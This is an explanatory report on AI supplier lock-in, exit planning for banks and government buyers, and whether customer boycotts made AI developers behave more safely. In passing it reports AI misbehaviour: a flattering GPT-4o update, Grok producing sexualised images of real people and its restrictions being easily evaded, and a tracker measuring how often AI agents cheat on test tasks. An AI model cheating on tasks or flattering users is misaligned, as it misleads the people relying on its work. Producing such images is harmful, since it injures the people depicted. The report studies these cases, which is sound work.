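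RegTech Analyst warns against relying on tests in which a firm restores its systems at the same supplier after a simulated failure. Such a test shows that the firm can recover from an outage, but gives little evidence that it could manage a forced move, when it may lose some of its access and the new system may not exist yet.

Elderson cites a 2023 ransomware attack on the New York branch of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, the world's largest bank by assets, which disrupted trading in US government debt. The bank had to improvise and settle its obligations by hand, reportedly by sending a courier across Manhattan with a USB stick. The trades went through, but a bank could hardly operate that way for a month.

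Rehearsals can also lead banks to fix the problems they reveal. In 2024 the ECB tested how 109 banks would respond to a severe cyberattack and examined 28 of them more thoroughly. By June 2026 the banks had fixed almost three-quarters of the problems it found. This is only indirect evidence for exit plans, because the exercise tested recovery from an attack, and supervisors were pressing the banks to act. Forvis Mazars' *The EBA publishes Report on banks' dry run testing* describes a similar finding about plans for financial crises, where rehearsals worked better as part of a bank's normal risk management than when done only to satisfy supervisors.

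### What governments ask for when they buy

A government agency has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract. In April 2025, the White House budget office told US agencies to use that power. Its memorandum M-25-22, Vought's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), requires AI contracts to include terms that keep switching from becoming too expensive, such as portable data and models, transfer of knowledge from the vendor, and rights to code and models that the vendor produces under the contract.

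Agencies should also decide in advance, where practicable, what would make them stop using a system, such as higher costs or worse performance. The memorandum encourages them to require vendors to restore the previous version if an update falls short. When agencies evaluate a system independently, they must use their own test data, which the vendor should not be able to see. The same tests would help agencies judge a replacement.

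The rules cover renewals and contracts from solicitations issued since about October 2025, so some older contracts may run for years without them. They exempt AI in national security systems, which would include Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks. They also exempt common commercial products with AI built in, such as a word processor that suggests text. The memorandum does not require agencies to rehearse a switch.

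Under a July 2025 executive order on political bias in language models, a vendor that breaks the order's requirements and fails to fix the problem must pay to remove its system. This makes leaving cheaper for the agency, but only in that case.

Budget rules can still make it hard to leave. According to the CMA's *Appendix K Public sector procurement*, Oracle told Britain's cloud inquiry that some government agencies may be legally unable to accept a short-term loss on switching in return for a long-term saving. Oracle has an interest in making this argument because it wants to win customers from larger cloud providers. But an agency under such a restriction could not make a switch that took 15 months to pay for itself, however good its contract's exit terms were.

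### What a contract can secure

Private customers can negotiate similar terms, within limits:

| Term | What it can secure | What it cannot secure |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before a model retires | Time to test another model | Another model that works as well |
| Return of data | Prompts, records and examples in a usable format | The supplier's own model |
| Help with the move | Documents, access and staff time | Help from a supplier that has collapsed |
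| Compensation for suspension | Money | Access that a government has forbidden |

A hospital that buys an AI scribe usually has no contract with the company that makes the underlying model. The scribe's vendor can promise to restore an older version of the model only if the model maker still offers it, and can give the hospital only as much notice of a change as it receives itself. Such chains are often long. The ECB found that banks' outsourcing contracts had four subcontractors on average.

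Contracts protect customers least when a government orders a suspension. After the US government forced Anthropic to suspend two models in June 2026, Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026) noted that most AI contracts contain broad terms allowing suspension for regulatory compliance. A customer that loses access this way may therefore have no claim. A large customer might negotiate a refund or a right to cancel. If the contract caps compensation at a year's fees, as many software contracts do, a hospital that pays $200,000 a year can recover at most that amount, even if the disruption costs it millions.

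### Is a second supplier worth the money?

Critics of these rules can object that a second supplier is expensive and may fail at the same time as the first, because both rent the same cloud or depend on the same chips. The concern about concentration is well founded, since the ECB found that half of banks' spending on critical external services went to only 30 suppliers. Independence is also expensive. Large European and Asian banks plan to raise their spending on moving data out of US-owned clouds by 51% a year, which would more than triple it in three years, according to AsiaOne's *European, Asian banks to boost spending on 'data repatriation'* (2026).

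A shared cloud reduces the value of a backup without eliminating it. Suppose an AI supplier is unavailable 1% of the time, half because of its own faults and half because its cloud fails:

| Arrangement | Time without AI each year |
|---|---|
| One supplier | 3.7 days |
| Two suppliers on the same cloud | 1.8 days |
| Two suppliers on separate clouds | Less than an hour |

If keeping the backup ready costs $30,000 a year, it pays for itself when a day without AI costs more than about $16,500 if both suppliers run on the same cloud, or about $8,300 if they run on separate clouds. The calculation assumes that the two suppliers' faults are unrelated and that separate clouds fail independently.

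A second supplier is useful for more than outages. Even if both suppliers use the same cloud, the second still helps when the first raises its prices, retires a model or releases a careless update. Sharing chips is mostly a slower danger, because a shortage would tend to raise prices and tighten usage limits before it stopped a service. But an order against all American models could remove both suppliers on the same day.

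Banks also don't have to pay for two full copies of everything. For critical work in the cloud, the ECB suggests using several suppliers, spreading data centres across different places, or combining the cloud with a bank's own computers, according to PayTechLaw's *ECB Guide on Cloud Outsourcing*. Data centres in different places protect against a fire or power cut, but they don't help if the bank has to leave the supplier that runs them all.

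Elderson acknowledges that small and medium-sized banks may struggle to match the IT budgets of large ones. For some of them, practising the most urgent work by hand may be a better use of money than a second AI contract, if enough of their staff still know how to do it.

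## Has customers' leaving made AI developers behave more safely?

In the best-documented cases of 2025 and 2026, pressure from customers who left or threatened to leave was rarely enough on its own to make an AI developer more careful. OpenAI tightened its agreement with the Pentagon three days into a wave of cancellations, but journalists and some of its own staff were also criticising the deal. xAI restricted its chatbot Grok after governments intervened, while Grok was gaining users. Some customers have instead used their power to get fewer safeguards.

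### How many people left ChatGPT

Many ChatGPT users objected to the deal with the Pentagon that OpenAI announced on February 27, 2026. OpenAI had accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording that Anthropic refused, although it said it shared Anthropic's objections to mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives figures from the app-analytics company Sensor Tower. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.) On Saturday, February 28, Americans removed the ChatGPT app about four times as often as on the day before. Claude's US downloads doubled in two days and on March 2 overtook ChatGPT's for the first time.

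Far fewer people stopped using ChatGPT than these figures suggest. Its daily US users fell only 2% from the previous week. Its worldwide mobile audience was also 60 times the size of Claude's, so even if Claude had doubled its audience entirely with people who left ChatGPT, ChatGPT would have lost less than 2% of its own.

QuitGPT, the campaign behind the boycott, said 1.5 million people had cancelled paid subscriptions, as reported in MediaPost's *#QuitGPT Is A Real Protest*. No published figures confirm this, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Under Fire After US Military Agreement Triggers ChatGPT Subscription Cancellations*. The campaign began before the Pentagon deal, so some people must have left for other reasons.

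Even 1.5 million would be only 3% of the 50 million subscribers that OpenAI had reported, according to 9to5Mac. That is well below the 9.1% needed to make weakening a safeguard unprofitable in the earlier example. It is also close to what OpenAI may lose in an ordinary month. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* followed about 41,000 Americans who were paying for ChatGPT but not Claude in December 2025. By June 2026, 19.6% had stopped paying for ChatGPT, an average of more than 3% a month.

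Normal turnover may be higher still, because YipitData misses some cancellations. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) uses card payments to estimate that the four main providers each keep only 20% to 45% of their paying customers for a year. OpenAI could certainly detect a sudden jump in cancellations, but a steady loss of customers who cared about safety would be much harder to distinguish from normal turnover.

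### How long the shift lasted

Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) and the later edition in which Apptopia covers March track each app's share of daily US users:

| App | January 2026 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 45.3% | 38.7% |
| Gemini | 25.2% | About 25% |
| Grok | 15.2% | 13.5% |
| Claude | 1.5% | 10% |

Claude kept these gains and reached 13.1% in April, compared with 38.1% for ChatGPT, according to Apptopia. But ChatGPT had been losing about two percentage points a month throughout 2025, and it lost about 2.4 a month between January and April 2026, so most of its decline would probably have happened without the boycott.

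The anger seems to have faded faster. Sensor Tower figures cited by Futurism show that people removed ChatGPT 413% more often in March than a year earlier, but only 132% more often in April. According to techyes, ChatGPT also had 78% more monthly users in April than a year before, so removals per user were up only about 30%. AdNews' *Is ChatGPT headed the way of MSN?* (2026) notes that it reached a billion monthly users in June.

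People also had other reasons to choose Claude. It had entered Apple's top ten on February 13, two weeks before the Pentagon deal, after Super Bowl adverts that mocked OpenAI's plan to put ads in ChatGPT. BusinessGhana's *Claude subscriptions are rising* also credits the popularity of the coding tool Claude Code. Egan and colleagues found that switching rises around major model releases, but Nordqvist (2026) points out in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* that card records can't show why anyone switched.

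The number of consumers paying for Claude grew by about 75% between January and June, according to The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026). Among 2,439 people in YipitData's sample who were paying for both Claude and ChatGPT in December, 24.7% had kept only Claude by June and 5.0% only ChatGPT. The dispute may have introduced many people to Claude, but most of those who stayed for months probably also liked the product.

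### What OpenAI changed

On March 2, OpenAI published new contract language in an update to its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The original text barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information". According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), that wording did not cover location records, browsing histories and financial data that the government can buy from data brokers. The new text bans deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a further agreement.

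This is an improvement on paper, though the two sides had not yet signed it when Axios reported it. Its effect is hard to judge. The ban covers only "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance, so it may not apply when a search aimed at foreigners also collects data on Americans. OpenAI says its filters and security-cleared staff will enforce the limits, but outsiders can't check how anyone uses a model on a classified network. The Intercept (2026) reported that OpenAI's confused messages that week had raised further doubts about its willingness to stand up to the government.

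The cancellations were only one source of pressure. Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* argued that a promise to stay within the law means little when governments stretch what the law allows. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said the first version "left legitimate questions unanswered", according to TechRadar. Townhall also mentions signatures from almost 500 OpenAI and Google employees. The Pentagon had good reason to accept the change, because it needed a replacement for Claude and said it had never intended mass surveillance.

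If 1.5 million people stopped paying OpenAI $20 a month, it would lose $360 million a year. That is about 1.2% of OpenAI's annual revenue target, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* puts at roughly $30 billion. The loss could still exceed the value of OpenAI's Pentagon deal, if that deal was similar in size to Anthropic's disputed contract of up to $200 million.

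But within days, before OpenAI could know how many people would stay away, its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Pentagon to rework the contract. He told employees that the rushed announcement had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". He sounded more concerned about OpenAI's reputation than its subscription income. The customers who left probably helped bring about the amendment, mainly by making the criticism bigger news.

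### What happened in older boycotts

This would fit the sociologist Brayden King's finding that boycotts of US companies worked more by threatening a company's reputation than by reducing its sales. Companies can give in before they have lost much money because they fear the effects of continued bad publicity. King studied only boycotts that newspapers covered, and the others presumably achieved less.

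WhatsApp's experience in 2021 suggests that a company can concede little even when many users turn to rivals. In January it told users to accept new privacy terms or lose access. Many feared that it would share more of their data with its owner, Facebook, and millions installed the rival apps Signal and Telegram. WhatsApp postponed the deadline by three months and later dropped its threat to cut off people who refused, but it kept the new terms. Many who installed another app also kept WhatsApp because their contacts were still there.

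ChatGPT's users got a change in the substance of OpenAI's agreement, whereas WhatsApp's users mostly got more time. Neither company gave up its plan.

### Grok gained users during its scandal

Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, is an example of a product that harmed people who were not its customers. In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to undress women and children in real photographs. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports estimates that Grok created and publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

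Grok's share of daily US chatbot users then rose from 12% in December to 15.2% in January. Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026) gives slightly higher figures from Apptopia, 14% and 17.8%. Kantrowitz (2026) reports that downloads surged just as news of the images broke. Some newcomers may have wanted the image tool, and others may have heard of Grok for the first time. Grok's share had also been growing since September, so the scandal may not have caused the rise. Some people surely left in disgust, but xAI gained more users than it lost.

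xAI acted in two steps. In early January it limited who could create and edit images. On January 14 it blocked everyone on X, including paying subscribers, from using Grok to edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). By then California's attorney general had opened an investigation, and several countries had blocked Grok or begun their own inquiries, as LexisNexis relates.

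National blocks and investigations came too close together for their timing to separate their effects, but the scope of X's restrictions provides some evidence. X stopped users from generating images of people in bikinis or underwear only where such images were illegal, which looks like a direct response to the law. But the ban on editing photographs of real people applied everywhere, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. If X had cared only about getting unblocked, it could have limited that ban to the countries concerned, so the California investigation and worldwide publicity are more likely reasons for the broader rule.

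Three US senators also asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores, according to *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office. Removal would have made it much harder for X to gain new users, regardless of what its existing users thought of the images.

The women in the pictures had no comparable power. Many may never have used Grok, and cancelling a subscription would not have stopped a stranger from uploading their photographs. They needed someone who could impose a rule on people who were happy with the product.

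### When customers want fewer safeguards

Customers can push a developer to behave more safely or less safely. In 2025, many users complained that an update had made GPT-4o so flattering that they could not use it, and OpenAI withdrew the update after a week, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026). This is probably the clearest case of users themselves making a chatbot safer. They encountered the fault in ordinary conversations and found it annoying.

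A few months later, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a model that it thought caused less unhealthy reliance, then brought GPT-4o back because users protested. In October Altman promised a version of ChatGPT that could behave more like GPT-4o for users who wanted it. In Wu's classification, the protesters' demands included more control over model changes and an end to portrayals of GPT-4o's users as addicted or delusional. Competition rewards a developer for keeping behaviour that customers enjoy, even when that behaviour worries its safety team.

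The Pentagon put more pressure on Anthropic when it dropped the company for keeping its safeguards. At its full value, the lost contract was worth as much as a year of $20 monthly subscriptions from 833,000 people. One large customer can outweigh hundreds of thousands of small ones without having to organise a campaign.

Anthropic's refusal also won it customers. Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). The safeguard drove away one buyer but attracted others, so the pressure on a developer depends on which customers it most wants to keep. A company that sells mainly to the military would have had much less reason to refuse.

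### Can buyers see which model is safer?

The Pentagon dispute was unusually easy for customers to follow, because it was about a policy that news reports could explain in a sentence. Most differences in safety are harder to see. In early December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 test scenarios. The differences are large:

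| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

A customer who relied on brand could easily choose badly, since Google made both the third-best model in this table and the worst. Customers could discover the largest differences if they knew how to recognise cheating. Someone who carefully checked 20 runs of Grok 4.7 in these scenarios would almost certainly catch it cheating. But they would have a 43% chance of finding no cheating in 20 runs of Claude Fable 5.2 and an 85% chance with GPT-6.2 Astra, so 20 runs would hardly distinguish those two models. Models may also cheat less often on everyday tasks than in Gray Swan's tests.

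The tracker is too new to show whether buyers respond to it, and there seems to be no good earlier evidence that AI purchases follow safety scores. Egan and colleagues found that consumers are very sensitive to price and have only weak preferences for particular providers. They could therefore move to a safer model without much reluctance, but the study does not show that they would. It covers people who pay by card and leaves out companies, which have more at stake when an agent cheats and are better able to test the agent.

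Published scores have had mixed effects in other industries. British bank customers mostly ignore them. Some American phone users left the worst-rated network, but they could also tell from their own failed calls that the service was poor. AI buyers may respond to cheating more than to many other safety problems, because cheating spoils the work they are paying for. They have less reason to respond when the harm falls on someone else.

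Researchers could test whether the scores affect sales by following the models whose scores surprised people. If Gemini 3.8 Flash lost business after the tracker appeared, while similar models with better scores and similar prices did not, the scores would be a likely cause. Researchers would have to exclude weeks when a major new model came out, since a release alone makes people switch.

### What governments, courts and the press achieved

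Users got results quickly when a fault bothered them or was easy to understand. OpenAI withdrew the flattering update in a week and amended its Pentagon agreement in three days, both without an order from a regulator or court. The government was the other party to the Pentagon agreement, so it had little reason to demand tighter limits on itself.

Where customers were content, governments did more than customers to make AI developers behave more safely. This happened with Grok, and again when the US government set safety conditions for Fable 5's return while many customers mainly wanted their access restored. Legal pressure also led Character.AI to bar minors from open-ended chats, whereas a family that cancelled its account would have protected only its own child.

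Journalists usually could not force a change, but they gave the other groups information to act on. The estimate of 1.8 million images showed that Grok's behaviour went beyond a few shocking examples. Reporting on OpenAI's contract explained how the original limits had not covered purchased data, which few subscribers would have worked out from the legal text.

Government pressure also has weaknesses. The Pentagon used it to punish a developer for keeping safeguards, and a developer may satisfy a regulator with a change that does not work. After X announced its new restriction on Grok, TechSpot cited reports that people could already get around it easily.
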